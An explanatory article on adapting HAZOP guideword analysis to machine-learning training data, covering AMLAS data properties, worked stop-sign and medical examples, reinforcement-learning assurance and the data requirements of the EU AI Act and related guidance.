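# Guidewords and parameters for training data, labels and data pipelines

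## How guideword analysis works and what a data pipeline contains

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a safety method in which a team of engineers works through a design one piece at a time and looks for ways the system could depart from what its designers intended. The team uses a fixed list of prompts called guidewords, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late", and combines each with a parameter, an attribute of the design such as flow or pressure. For example, "more" and "pressure" give the deviation "pressure too high". The team then discusses the deviation's possible causes, its consequences and the protections that already exist. The method dates from the 1970s, according to *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016), and the process industries still use it widely. Engineers now also apply it to software, railways, medical devices and written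 procedures.

More recently, safety engineers have applied guidewords to the data used to train machine-learning models. These models learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so a fault in the examples can become a fault in the model. Data also moves through a series of steps, much as fluid moves through a plant, but it is less obvious that a method designed for pipes can find faults in a dataset.

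### The HAZOP procedure

The international reference standard is IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It replaced the first edition, published in 2001. Its central idea is design intent, the behaviour the designer wants or specifies for each attribute of the thing under study. A deviation is a departure from that intent. IEC calls the piece under study a "part" and its attributes "properties", while process engineers usually call them a node and its parameters.

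The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe how a session runs. Five to eight people take part under an experienced chair who is independent of the operator. They include the design and process engineers and, preferably, the person who will run the plant. The process designer explains what the first node is for and the conditions it should operate under. The chair then takes the team through the guidewords one by one. For each credible deviation, the team records the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. If the safeguards look too weak, the team names someone to work out a remedy. The meeting is for finding problems, so the team defers any it cannot settle quickly. After the last guideword, the team moves to the next node.

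IEC gives seven basic guidewords and four more for time and sequence.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a process plant |
|---|---|---|
| No (or not) | Complete negation of the intent | No forward flow |
| More | Quantitative increase | Pressure too high |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Flow too low |
| As well as | Qualitative increase: the intent plus something else | Impurities in the fluid |
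| Part of | Qualitative decrease: only some of the intent | One component of a mixture missing |
| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | Backflow |
| Other than | Complete substitution | A different substance in the pipe |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | A valve opens ahead of schedule |
| Late | Too late by the clock | A valve opens behind schedule |
| Before | Too soon in a sequence | Heating starts before the vessel is full |
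| After | Too late in a sequence | Cooling starts after the reaction has peaked |

The New South Wales Department of Planning illustrates the method with a hypothetical refinery that distils kerosene from waste solvent. One node is the feed line into the distillation column, with a valve pre-set to the desired flow rate. A faulty flow controller could cause "more flow". Liquid would then rise in the column, flood the outlet line of the reboiler (the heater that boils the solvent) and stop the process, so the team recommends a high-flow alarm. A failed pump or a jammed valve could cause "less flow", but the temperature controller can compensate, so the worksheet entry reads "Not a problem". "Reverse flow" at the condenser is dangerous because the column cools after a shutdown and draws in air through the vent, and that air can form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour at the next start-up.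 The remedy is to bleed in nitrogen during shutdown.

All three entries are real deviations, but the first reduces production, the second does no harm, and only the third could blow up the plant. Guidewords help the team generate possible deviations, and the team uses its knowledge of the plant to decide which ones matter.

IEC presents the analysis as a matrix of guidewords against parameters, in which some cells stay empty because the pair makes no sense. *Understanding HAZOP Deviations*, a note by the process-safety consultancy Primatech, gives "no temperature" as an example. Other pairs need rewording, so "as well as composition" becomes "contamination". One pair can also cover several deviations, as "as well as flow" does with an unwanted chemical reaction and foaming. Primatech also warns that beginners write down a cause or a consequence instead of the deviation. If a fitter replaces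 a gasket with one of the wrong specification and it leaks, the wrong specification is the deviation and the leak is its consequence. The same mistake is easy to make with data. "The model is biased" describes a consequence, and the team still has to find what departed from intent in the dataset.

The method has known limits even in the fields where it is normally used. Guiochet points out that the whole analysis depends on the choice of parameters, and that there is no systematic way to adapt the guidewords to a new field. The number of combinations also grows quickly. In his study of a robot that helps patients stand up, applying six guidewords to the nine conditions for that single operation produced 54 possible deviations.

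### The steps of a supervised learning pipeline

The IEC standard allows HAZOP to be used on more than fluids. It counts data as a kind of material, allows a node to be a step in a procedure, and recommends the method for systems through which information flows. A machine-learning pipeline is such a system. In supervised learning, the most relevant case here, every example pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should give.

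The first step is collection, in which developers measure or photograph the real world, run a simulation, or reuse an existing dataset. During ingestion, the next step, software extracts the records from their sources, transforms them into a common format and loads them into storage. *Management of Machine Learning Lifecycle Artifacts* (2022), a survey of the tools for this work, counts such extract-transform-load pipelines among the infrastructure that machine learning usually needs.

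Labelling attaches an answer to each sample, and people often do it by hand. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, treat it as a form of preprocessing, which they define as any operation that turns each raw sample into one adjusted sample, such as resizing images to a common format. Labelling still deserves its own node in a HAZOP, because its intent concerns a sample's meaning rather than its format. Developers use augmentation to turn one sample into many, for instance by darkening daytime photographs, when more real samples would be too costly, slow or dangerous to collect.

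Developers then split the data into training, validation and test sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set for repeated checks during training, so that they can adjust the learning algorithm's settings. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to measure how the model performs on new inputs. Ashmore and colleagues call the test set verification data and keep it separate so that an independent team can use it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimize a loss function, which measures the model's error on the training data. In deployment, engineers build the finished model into a larger system, monitor it and update it. The order is not strict. If test results are poor, developers go back to collect or relabel data, and they can use data from operation to build the next version.

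The meaning of "intent" changes from step to step. The entries below are invented examples for a camera model that reads traffic lights for a car on British roads.

| Step | What a stated intent could look like |
|---|---|
| Collection | At least 5,000 images of each signal colour, by day, at night and in rain |
| Ingestion | Every recorded image reaches storage exactly once, with its time and camera number |
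| Labelling | Each label gives the colour of the signal that governs the car's own lane |
| Preprocessing | Resizing leaves the lit lamp recognisable |
| Augmentation | Darkened copies look like real night images and keep the correct label |
| Splitting | No junction appears in both the training set and the test set |
| Training | The loss function penalises reading red as green more than reading green as red |
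| Deployment | The car's camera delivers images like those in the training set |

Some of these intents concern quantities, as in a plant. Others concern meaning, such as which lane a signal governs, or a relation between two sets of data. The basic guidewords need more interpretation for these other intents, so several authors have rewritten the guidewords for data.

### Why a dataset has no design value of its own

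In the refinery, "more flow" has a clear meaning because an engineer has already chosen the flow rate. "More samples" is unclear until somebody has written a data requirement, a statement of what the data must contain for its intended use. Without one, the team has no shared basis for calling a dataset of 40,000 images too large or too small, and each member measures it against whatever they happen to have in mind. IEC likewise requires a design intent as the baseline for every HAZOP. The study's value depends on how complete and accurate the design intent is, but checking it is outside the scope of the study.

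Training data, as Ashmore and colleagues put it, "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model". Developers use learning from examples largely because they cannot write down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so the examples take the place of the specification. But a team that treats the dataset as the specification can never find a deviation in it, because the team is comparing the dataset with itself. The team has to take the intent instead from the requirements on the whole system and from the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

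Interviews in the car industry suggest that this outside statement is often missing or weak. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies about the software cars use to perceive their surroundings. They found that a lack of metrics for data quality and unclear definitions of annotation quality made specifications hard to write. They argue that a data specification logically comes before data selection, because selecting the right images requires knowing which images are right. Participants in a follow-up workshop put less emphasis on specification. When they voted on which data issues mattered most, data selection drew 13% of the 46 votes and data specification 7%, or about three votes. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), another interview study, one participant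 said that writing a data specification is very different from writing a functional one, and another said that it has to be developed by trial with the supplier.

The problem is worst for labels. For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues held 19 interviews about the instructions given to annotators of driving data. One interviewee called writing these instructions "mostly an ad hoc process" that develops alongside data collection. In one of the study's examples, annotators do not know whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. If the instructions leave that open, a team can tell that two annotators disagree, but not whether either label is wrong. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) adds that even when developers write data requirements, they tend to cover size, balance and completeness but omit the properties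 of the annotation.

This evidence is narrower than the number of studies implies, because it comes from a single industry and Eric Knauss and Jennifer Horkoff co-authored both the Heyn and the Saeeda studies. Saeeda and colleagues also found that manufacturers and their suppliers keep version-controlled annotation guidelines and draw on published standards. Together, the studies suggest that intent often exists but is incomplete and keeps changing.

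Better discipline would only partly fix that. One of Saeeda's interviewees said that guidelines cannot be concise and also cover every case, and another said that images are inherently ambiguous. Guidelines also change mid-project, and sometimes whole batches go back for correction. IEC expects the team to correct an inaccurate design description before the examination begins, and to review old studies when the intent changes. A refinery may need such a review every few years, but a dataset under active labelling could need one after every revision of the guidelines, and few teams would have the patience for that.

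Even with a perfect requirement, training data would differ from a process plant in two other ways. First, many properties of data belong to the whole collection, so no single photograph can show that night scenes are too rare, whereas a gauge on one pipe can show that the flow is too low. Second, the consequences of a deviation are harder to predict. A process engineer can use known physics to reason from low flow to overheating, but no comparable rule links a shortage of one kind of image to a particular mistake by the model. Ashmore and colleagues listed the effect of such imbalances on model performance as an open problem.

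### Defect, error, failure and hazard

A HAZOP worksheet for data therefore has to distinguish between data defects, model errors, system failures, hazards and harm, which people often conflate in everyday speech. Suppose that annotators have labelled some photographs of red traffic lights as green because low sun had washed out the lamps. The wrong labels are a data defect, a deviation actually present in the dataset. If the trained model later reads a red light in low sun as green, that output is a model error. If the car drives on because no other component overrides the reading, the system has failed. The resulting hazard is a car crossing a junction against a red light, which leads to harm only if someone is in the way.

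Each step in this chain does not always lead to the next. A few wrong labels among thousands of correct ones may not change the model's behaviour, and a second sensor or a stored map may stop the car even if the model misreads the light. The chain can also start at a later step. A model trained on faultless data can still misread a light, and the brakes can fail even when the model reads every light correctly.

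Nor do all model errors lead towards a hazard. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the same example and class red read as green as safety-critical and other misreadings as matters of performance. (A car that brakes hard at a green light with a lorry close behind might deserve a third class.) Their general measure of model error is the probability that the model misclassifies the next random input:

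λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here I(x) equals 1 if the model misclassifies input x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of meeting x in use. The formula weights each mistake by how often the situation arises, not by how much damage it could do. A model with a very low λ can still make its few mistakes at red lights, so Dong and colleagues want safety analysis of the whole system to decide which misclassifications count.

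Definitions of "hazard" differ enough to cause problems when analysts fill in a worksheet. IEC defines a hazard as a source of potential harm. The sample study by the New South Wales Department of Planning defines it as a deviation that could cause damage, injury or loss. Under that definition, a single wrong label might qualify, and an analyst could list hundreds of hazards in a dataset without tracing any of them to harm on the road. Reserving the word for a state of the whole system is safer. A weakness that developers introduce, and that can harm someone only through the system's later behaviour, is a latent hazard.

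Dong and colleagues feed the results of a HAZOP into a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, and try the method out on an underwater vehicle. Because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences, they first write out each chain of events from cause to consequence. The lowest entries in such a tree are typically component failures, such as one type of misclassification. A guideword study of training data starts at least one level below that, so whoever carries it out also has to work out how the data defect leads to the misclassification.

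## Data properties in machine-learning assurance guidance

A guideword study needs data requirements as its baseline, and guidance on machine-learning safety supplies headings for them. In 2019 Ashmore and colleagues proposed that training data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Researchers at the University of York then built these four properties into a development process called AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the process in full.

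The four properties have stayed the same since. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) restates them and adds a worked example. The paper deals mainly with conventional models such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. In August 2026, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page mentioned no revised edition.

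### The four properties

Data are relevant if they match the system's task and the place where it will operate. A dataset of German road signs is not relevant to a car for British roads. Ashmore and colleagues also include data leakage under relevance. Leakage occurs when training data contain information that the deployed system will not have. For example, if a hospital gives distinctive identifiers to patients it has already diagnosed, a model could learn to recognise the identifier instead of the disease.

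Complete data are spread suitably across the possible inputs, including combinations of features. If every cow in a dataset stands on grass and every camel on sand, the dataset is incomplete, and a model may learn the background instead of the animal. Balanced data are suitably distributed among the classes or features in the dataset. Accurate data reflect the real world without distortion from faulty sensors, wrong labels, or errors in the software that collects and processes the data.

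Completeness is how well a dataset covers the operating domain, and balance is how evenly its examples are spread across the categories within it. Suppose the traffic-light model from the previous section has 5,000 images each of red, amber and green, all taken in daylight. The colours are balanced, but the data are incomplete for a car that also drives at night. Another dataset might show every colour in every condition and still be unbalanced, with 9,000 green lights and 60 red ones. Anyone with the labels can find the imbalance by counting, but finding the missing conditions requires a description of where and when the car will drive.

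Ashmore and colleagues distinguish the inputs a model receives in normal operation from those it receives when another component fails or an attacker interferes. For example, a fly on the camera lens is part of normal operation, but a cracked lens is a failure. The absence of cracked-lens images is therefore a deviation only if the team has decided that the model must cope with a cracked lens.

### From a stop sign to a dataset

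AMLAS has six stages: scoping, machine-learning requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Together they produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The data stage comes third because its requirements depend on the two stages before it. Paterson and colleagues follow one example, a car that has to recognise stop signs, through these stages.

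The hazard in the example is that a car may miss a stop sign, drive into a junction and hit another vehicle. The safety engineers analyse braking distances and camera frame rates and conclude that the object detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. They limit false detections to less than 1% per frame, because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. They also require the detector to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

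In the second stage, developers turn these demands into measurable requirements for the model. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed objects, false detections and the overlap between predicted and true outlines. The model must score at least 0.90 and keep that score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Developers must also show that a model with this score finds the sign in 95% of frames, because the score does not establish that by itself.

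The third stage begins with the data requirements, which AMLAS calls artefact L. The stop sign example has five: images like those from the car's own camera, only signs found on British roads, outlines that enclose the whole sign, equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, and samples of every viable combination of the listed conditions. A separate justification report, artefact M, explains why these requirements are enough to make a safe model possible, usually using expert review and statistics. Hawkins and colleagues do not require the report to show that the model will be safe, because no dataset can guarantee that.

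The developers then produce development, internal test and verification datasets. They build the model with the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. An independent team is in charge of the verification data. It looks for realistic ways to make the model fail, and hides its samples from the developers so that they cannot tune the model to them. A log records the decisions made during collection, preprocessing and augmentation. Finally, the team validates the data against the requirements and justifies any discrepancy.

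In the stop-sign example, validation finds several problems with the data. Some images come from Germany, so the team removes those that show signs Britain does not use. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. Signs warning of particular animals are also rare, so the team merges them into one class. The team also discards surplus images of speed-limit signs.

The merger makes the classes more equal in size by no longer requiring the model to tell one animal warning from another. This does no harm if the car responds to all of them in the same way, but the example does not show that it does. The requirement for equal numbers is also weakly connected to the hazard, because the safety requirements concern stop signs and do not imply that a dataset needs as many wildlife warnings as stop signs.

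### Intents that a guideword can negate

The AMLAS data stage contains no guidewords, but its example requirements provide the intent to which guidewords can be applied. The first three requirements below come from Hawkins and colleagues and the last from Paterson and colleagues, but the deviations are invented.

| Property | Example requirement | Guideword | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
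| Relevance | "sensor positioning which is representative of that to be used on the vehicle" | Other than | The images come from a camera on the roof of a lorry |
| Completeness | Samples "gathered at all times of day", in sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting | Part of | No images show unlit country roads |
| Accuracy | Annotators mark each pedestrian at the "extremity closest to the roadway" | Other than | Annotators mark the centre of the body |
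| Balance | "an equal number of samples for each road sign" | Less | The dataset has 40 stop signs and 900 of every other sign |

The pedestrian example shows that whether a label is a deviation can depend on the written requirement. A sensible-looking label at the centre of the body is a deviation only because the car must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and the part of the body nearest the road is most at risk.

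Guidewords can also expose gaps in the requirements. Paterson and colleagues require each outline to contain the entire stop sign, even where something obscures it. Applying "more" to the outline's size shows that an outline around the whole photograph would comply. The requirement therefore needs an upper limit. Hawkins and colleagues give one for a pedestrian detector, whose outlines may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that fits around the pedestrian.

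A medical example has a similar gap. For a model that predicts the life expectancy of patients with liver failure, Hawkins and colleagues suggest samples that cover bilirubin levels from 5.13 to 32.49, which they take from the normal range for the blood test. Patients with failing livers often have levels far above normal, so a dataset could meet the requirement and still contain none of the sickest patients, for whom a wrong prediction may matter most. Applying the guideword "more" to bilirubin would probably lead a clinician to notice this gap.

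The intent can also differ between datasets. Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to validate all three datasets for completeness and balance. Four years later, Paterson and colleagues exempt the verification data from both, because a good verification set is deliberately weighted towards difficult cases. Fog in half the images could therefore be a defect in the development data but intended in the verification data. Each dataset needs its own node in the analysis, or at least its own line of intent.

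### Overlaps between the properties

The four properties are not independent, and their boundaries have changed. In 2021 Hawkins and colleagues applied balance to features such as gender as well as to classes. Their example is a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. In 2025 Paterson and colleagues mostly use balance for the number of samples in each class and completeness for the spread of features, so the shortage of women would now fit better under completeness. Either way, the team has to compare the dataset with the patients the model will be used on, because the shortage would not matter in a clinic that treated only men.

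Counting makes the overlap plain. Let n(c) be the number of samples for a combination of conditions c, such as a stop sign in heavy rain at night. A simple test of each property would be:

- Completeness: n(c) is at least 1 for every combination in the operating domain.
- Balance: n(c) is roughly the same for every combination.

If every combination has the same nonzero number of samples, none is missing, so perfect balance across all combinations guarantees completeness in this minimal sense. A dataset can be balanced but incomplete only when the team measures balance more coarsely, for instance by counting classes and ignoring the weather.

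Improving one property can also damage another. When the team discards surplus images of speed-limit signs, it may throw away the only one taken in fog. Adding synthetic rain fills a gap in completeness but may make the data less relevant, because synthetic rain may not look like real rain in camera images.

Overlap between headings is mostly a nuisance for a HAZOP team, because it puts the same defect on two lines of the worksheet. A defect that fits no heading is more serious, and poor representativeness almost fits none. For example, a dataset with equal numbers of every road sign does not match real roads, where some signs are far more common than others. The nearest heading is relevance, which Paterson and colleagues define as how well the data represent the operating environment. But their example requirements cover what each image shows, such as British signs, and not how often each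 kind of image occurs.

Other sources use more categories than AMLAS's four. Banks and Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, identify nine areas in which developers need confidence in training data, and general guidance on safety-related data lists 24 properties. AMLAS allows developers to add their own types of data requirement and requires them to justify the types they use.

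### Measuring the properties

Balance between classes is easy to measure by counting. Completeness is much harder. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obscuration:

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations

A team can search these combinations for gaps, such as having no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. However, the number of combinations depends on how finely the team divides each condition. The eight levels of obscuration run from 0% to 70% in steps of 10. Steps of 5 would give 15 levels and 31,605 combinations, and the measured completeness of a dataset with one image for each of the original combinations would fall from 100% to 53%.

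The calculation also includes only the conditions that someone thought to list. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot achieve completeness, and use the exercise to find gaps and explain why they are tolerable. This is reasonable, but a coverage percentage means little without the list of conditions used to calculate it.

Teams usually justify the relevance of data with an argument instead of a measurement. In the stop-sign example, the images come from a different camera, and the team accepts them because the resolution is identical and the performance "comparable". The example gives no limit on how much the cameras could differ. Teams can measure accuracy, for example as the share of wrong labels in a random sample, but only if the reviewers know the correct labels.

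In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues listed eleven unsolved problems in data management, spread across all four properties. They include measuring completeness over the operating domain and demonstrating that synthetic data are suitable. Methods have improved since, but in 2025 Paterson and colleagues wrote that researchers were still working on how to assure that a description of the operating domain is complete. Without a complete description, a team can find gaps in its data only relative to its own list of what the domain contains.

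### Where label correctness belongs

AMLAS treats label correctness as part of accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues suggest several checks, including agreement between at least three people on each label and expert review of a random sample. However, three people can agree on a wrong label if they share a misunderstanding. The way disagreements are settled can also change a model's measured accuracy, even when the model stays the same. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which one model's errors fell by 30%, in relative terms, when three specialists resolved their disagreements over the reference labels instead of taking a majority vote.

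Accuracy is too broad to be a single HAZOP parameter. It covers a badly calibrated sensor, a software fault that swaps two columns and an annotator who misunderstands the instructions. These have different causes and need different safeguards, so a team would do better to examine them at separate nodes. The AMLAS text also makes accuracy easy to overlook. Its opening instruction for data validation lists only relevance, completeness and balance, so a team that copied that instruction into a checklist would leave out the labels. The material on accuracy comes later in the same activity.

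AMLAS uses "completeness" only for coverage of the operating domain. It deals with missing values under preprocessing, where developers may, for example, estimate a missing blood pressure reading from the patient's age. A patient record without that reading is also incomplete in the everyday sense, but a worksheet that uses "completeness" for both will mix up two different defects.

### Use in healthcare

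*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the practice of two manufacturers. One had developed a model that helps radiologists read mammograms, and the other a model that identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care. Each company took part in three one-hour workshops. Both accepted that the four properties were important, but neither had been writing safety requirements for its data under those headings. Both took their data from partner healthcare organisations, where the records depend partly on which patients attend.

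The review also left unresolved which property covers drift, the change in data between training and later use. This fits the weakness over representativeness, because a dataset can meet all its requirements at validation and then match its patients less well every year. The review is small and not fully independent, since its authors include employees of two medical technology companies and Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote AMLAS. The question still deserves some weight because even supporters of AMLAS could not answer it.

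NHS Digital, the technology body for England's health service, later published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. It deals with drift outside the data stage. Manufacturers set a drift requirement with the other machine-learning safety requirements and show during deployment that the system meets it. A guideword study therefore needs a node for the data that arrive after release as well as one for the training dataset.

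None of the supplement's four properties mentions bias by name, so it says manufacturers should consider bias under all of them and set specific requirements, for example about ethnicity. It warns against assuming that old records are unbiased because they come from the hospital that will use the model. Staff, equipment, procedures and patient populations all change, and each change can affect the records. The supplement also cautions that a high overall score may hide poor performance on rare conditions, and it recommends that clinicians help validate the data.

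The supplement also lists HAZOP among techniques for finding hazards in the whole clinical system before the AMLAS stages begin. It does not suggest applying guidewords to the data.

### Reinforcement learning without a fixed dataset

The four properties are harder to apply when developers have no dataset to inspect. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores the results. The training data are the situations that arise during this process. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this case as AMLAS-RL.

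The four properties, the data requirements and the justification report remain, but a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the three datasets. The properties now apply mainly to the simulator. It is accurate if it reproduces real physics, complete if it covers the operating environment, and relevant if its simulated sensor readings resemble those of the deployed system. Balance concerns how the training plan encourages the agent to explore new situations and return to old ones.

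Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones. A HAZOP of the system had found that the risk to the goods becomes substantial at about 20 timesteps in those zones. The training plan placed the vehicle, the goal and the hazards at random. In 500 verification trials with random starting positions, the vehicle reached its goal 60.8% of the time, just above the required 60%. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6%, and the average time in unsafe zones rose from 15.5 to 23.5 timesteps, so the vehicle failed the requirements on both measures.

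Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the data stage to reconsider the plans. A guideword team might record "less" against the number of training runs that begin near an obstacle. A shortage of such runs is a plausible cause, but Imrie and colleagues did not retrain the vehicle with more of them, and starting beside an obstacle may be harder.

The reward function also affects which situations the agent explores, and therefore which data it learns from, but AMLAS-RL leaves its detailed design to the model-learning stage. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and leave it for future work. A team that examined only the training plan could approve the random starting positions and still get an agent that spends most of its training in a small part of the simulated environment.

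## Data properties in standards and law

AMLAS is voluntary, so developers can choose headings other than its four. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies AI systems by risk, and developers of high-risk systems will soon have to meet the legal requirements for data in Article 10. A company that certifies ships and a consultancy working for Britain's nuclear regulator have also published lists of data properties, which are not law. The texts cover similar properties but sometimes define the same word differently. A team that takes its design intent from one of them may therefore find a deviation that a team using another would miss.

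### What Article 10 requires

The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the wording as amended to 27 July 2026. Training, validation and test datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. They must have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. A developer whose system ranks job applicants in Finland therefore cannot assume that American data is suitable.

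The qualifying phrases matter because hardly any large dataset could be complete and free of errors, as the Commission's first proposal would have required without qualification. The plain-language summary above the current article still omits the qualifiers and calls for data that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors". A team that copied this wording into its data requirements would have to record a single mislabelled image as a departure from intent. The summary also applies the requirements to every dataset used in a high-risk system, whereas the article covers only the test data when developers do not train a model. The European Commission warns that its summaries are not legally binding.

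Article 10 also sets data management requirements that resemble the preparation for a HAZOP. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, which is close to a written design intent. They must assess whether enough suitable data exist, examine the data for biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. The article prescribes no method for finding these gaps, so a developer could use a guideword study.

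The article lists annotation and labelling among the operations that developers must manage, but its sentence on errors does not mention labels. In the version reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act) applies the same qualities to datasets "including the labels". Recitals create no duties by themselves, but courts use them to interpret a law.

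Developers may also meet the criteria with a combination of datasets. This is sensible for a developer who buys daytime images from one supplier and night-time images from another. Read literally, though, the rule would also allow a training set with no night-time images and a test set full of them. Together the two sets might look representative, but the model would have learned nothing about night-time scenes.

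To check whether its data represent an ethnic group, a team usually needs to know people's ethnicity, but EU law restricts the use of such data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the exception for detecting and correcting bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Developers may use sensitive data for this purpose only where it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. If they retrain the model a year later, they may be unable to repeat the check on the same records.

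### Dates and sectors

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 10. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification and emotion recognition. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

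The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay partly to late technical standards. A developer who follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has recognised for the purpose, is presumed to comply. In July 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting standards on dataset quality and governance and on managing bias. Without them, developers have to decide for themselves what "sufficiently representative" means.

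The AI Act's data requirements apply less directly to aircraft and machinery. When the Commission writes rules for AI safety components under aviation law, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account". For machinery, it must add health and safety requirements that ensure the Act's requirements "are reflected", and the added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The aviation wording is looser, so the data requirements for an aircraft system could differ more from Article 10 than those for an industrial robot.

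### One meaning, several words

Bureau Veritas is a classification society, a company that inspects ships against its own technical rules. Its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) names ten dimensions of data quality and gives an example condition for each. The guidelines are recommendations, and they exclude language models. Adelard, a consultancy, wrote *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (March 2026) for the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The report proposes three principles for data: relevance, integrity, and "sufficiency and completeness". It is advice and is not binding.

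The table shows which word, if any, each text uses for seven meanings.

| Meaning | AI Act, Article 10 | Bureau Veritas | Adelard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: samples span the operating domain | "Complete", on one reading; also the intended "setting" | "Real-world representation" | "Sufficiency and completeness" |
| Missingness: values or records are absent | "Complete", on another reading | "Completeness" | "Data integrity" |
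| Representativeness: the data match the distribution in use | "Sufficiently representative" | "Real-world representation" | "Representative" |
| Balance: how samples are shared among classes | Nearest term: "appropriate statistical properties" | "Volume"; "class balancing" | No term among its principles |
| Label correctness | "Free of errors" | "Accuracy and validity" | "Data integrity" |
| Timeliness | No property; "updating" is a preparation step | "Timeliness" | No term among its principles |
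| Provenance: where the data came from | "Origin of data" | "Data provenance" | "Provenance" |

The texts agree most on provenance, perhaps because recording it requires no judgement of quality. Balance is the hardest property to categorise. Bureau Veritas's example condition for "volume" is to create extra samples for under-represented classes, so a dataset with a million tankers and twelve sailing boats could fail on volume despite its size.

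The Bureau Veritas guidelines use "timeliness" in two senses. In the list of quality dimensions, it means how quickly live data reach the model. In the example dataset records, it means when the data were collected and last updated. Applying the guideword "late" to timeliness could therefore produce two unrelated deviations: a radar reading that arrives three seconds after the ship needs it, and a training set that predates a new type of vessel.

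A representative sample may be a poor training set. Adelard notes that data distributed exactly as in operation will contain few unusual events, and suggests over-representing the inputs for which a mistake would be most dangerous. Suppose a plant has a leak during one hour in 10,000. A representative sample of 50,000 hours would contain about five hours of leaks, probably too few for a model to learn what different leaks look like. Adding 500 more hours of leaks would give the model more examples but make the data less representative. The written intent should record that choice, or a later reviewer could mistake it for a defect.

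ISO/IEC 5259-2, which sets out measures of data quality for machine learning, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI safety in road vehicles, are also relevant to this vocabulary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells both, whereas Article 10, the Bureau Veritas guidelines and the Adelard report are free to read. A supplier and a customer who want to use the ISO definitions in a contract therefore both need access to the text.

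### A dataset that is both complete and incomplete

One of the example datasets in the Bureau Veritas guidelines contains 50,000 annotated images for detecting vessels and obstacles, most of them taken in daylight. Suppose each image should have four values (a label, a time, a position and a camera number) and all 200,000 are present. Suppose also that the ship sails by day, at dusk and at night, in clear weather, rain and fog, which makes nine combinations. The images show only four of these: daylight in all three kinds of weather, and dusk in clear weather.

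Two calculations give different answers about whether the dataset is complete:

- Missing values: 0 ÷ 200,000 = 0%
- Combinations covered: 4 ÷ 9 = 44%

Bureau Veritas's example condition for completeness is that missing values are imputed, meaning replaced with estimates. This dataset has no missing values, so it passes. But it is incomplete as Adelard's third principle and AMLAS use the term, because the images omit five combinations of conditions in which the ship will sail.

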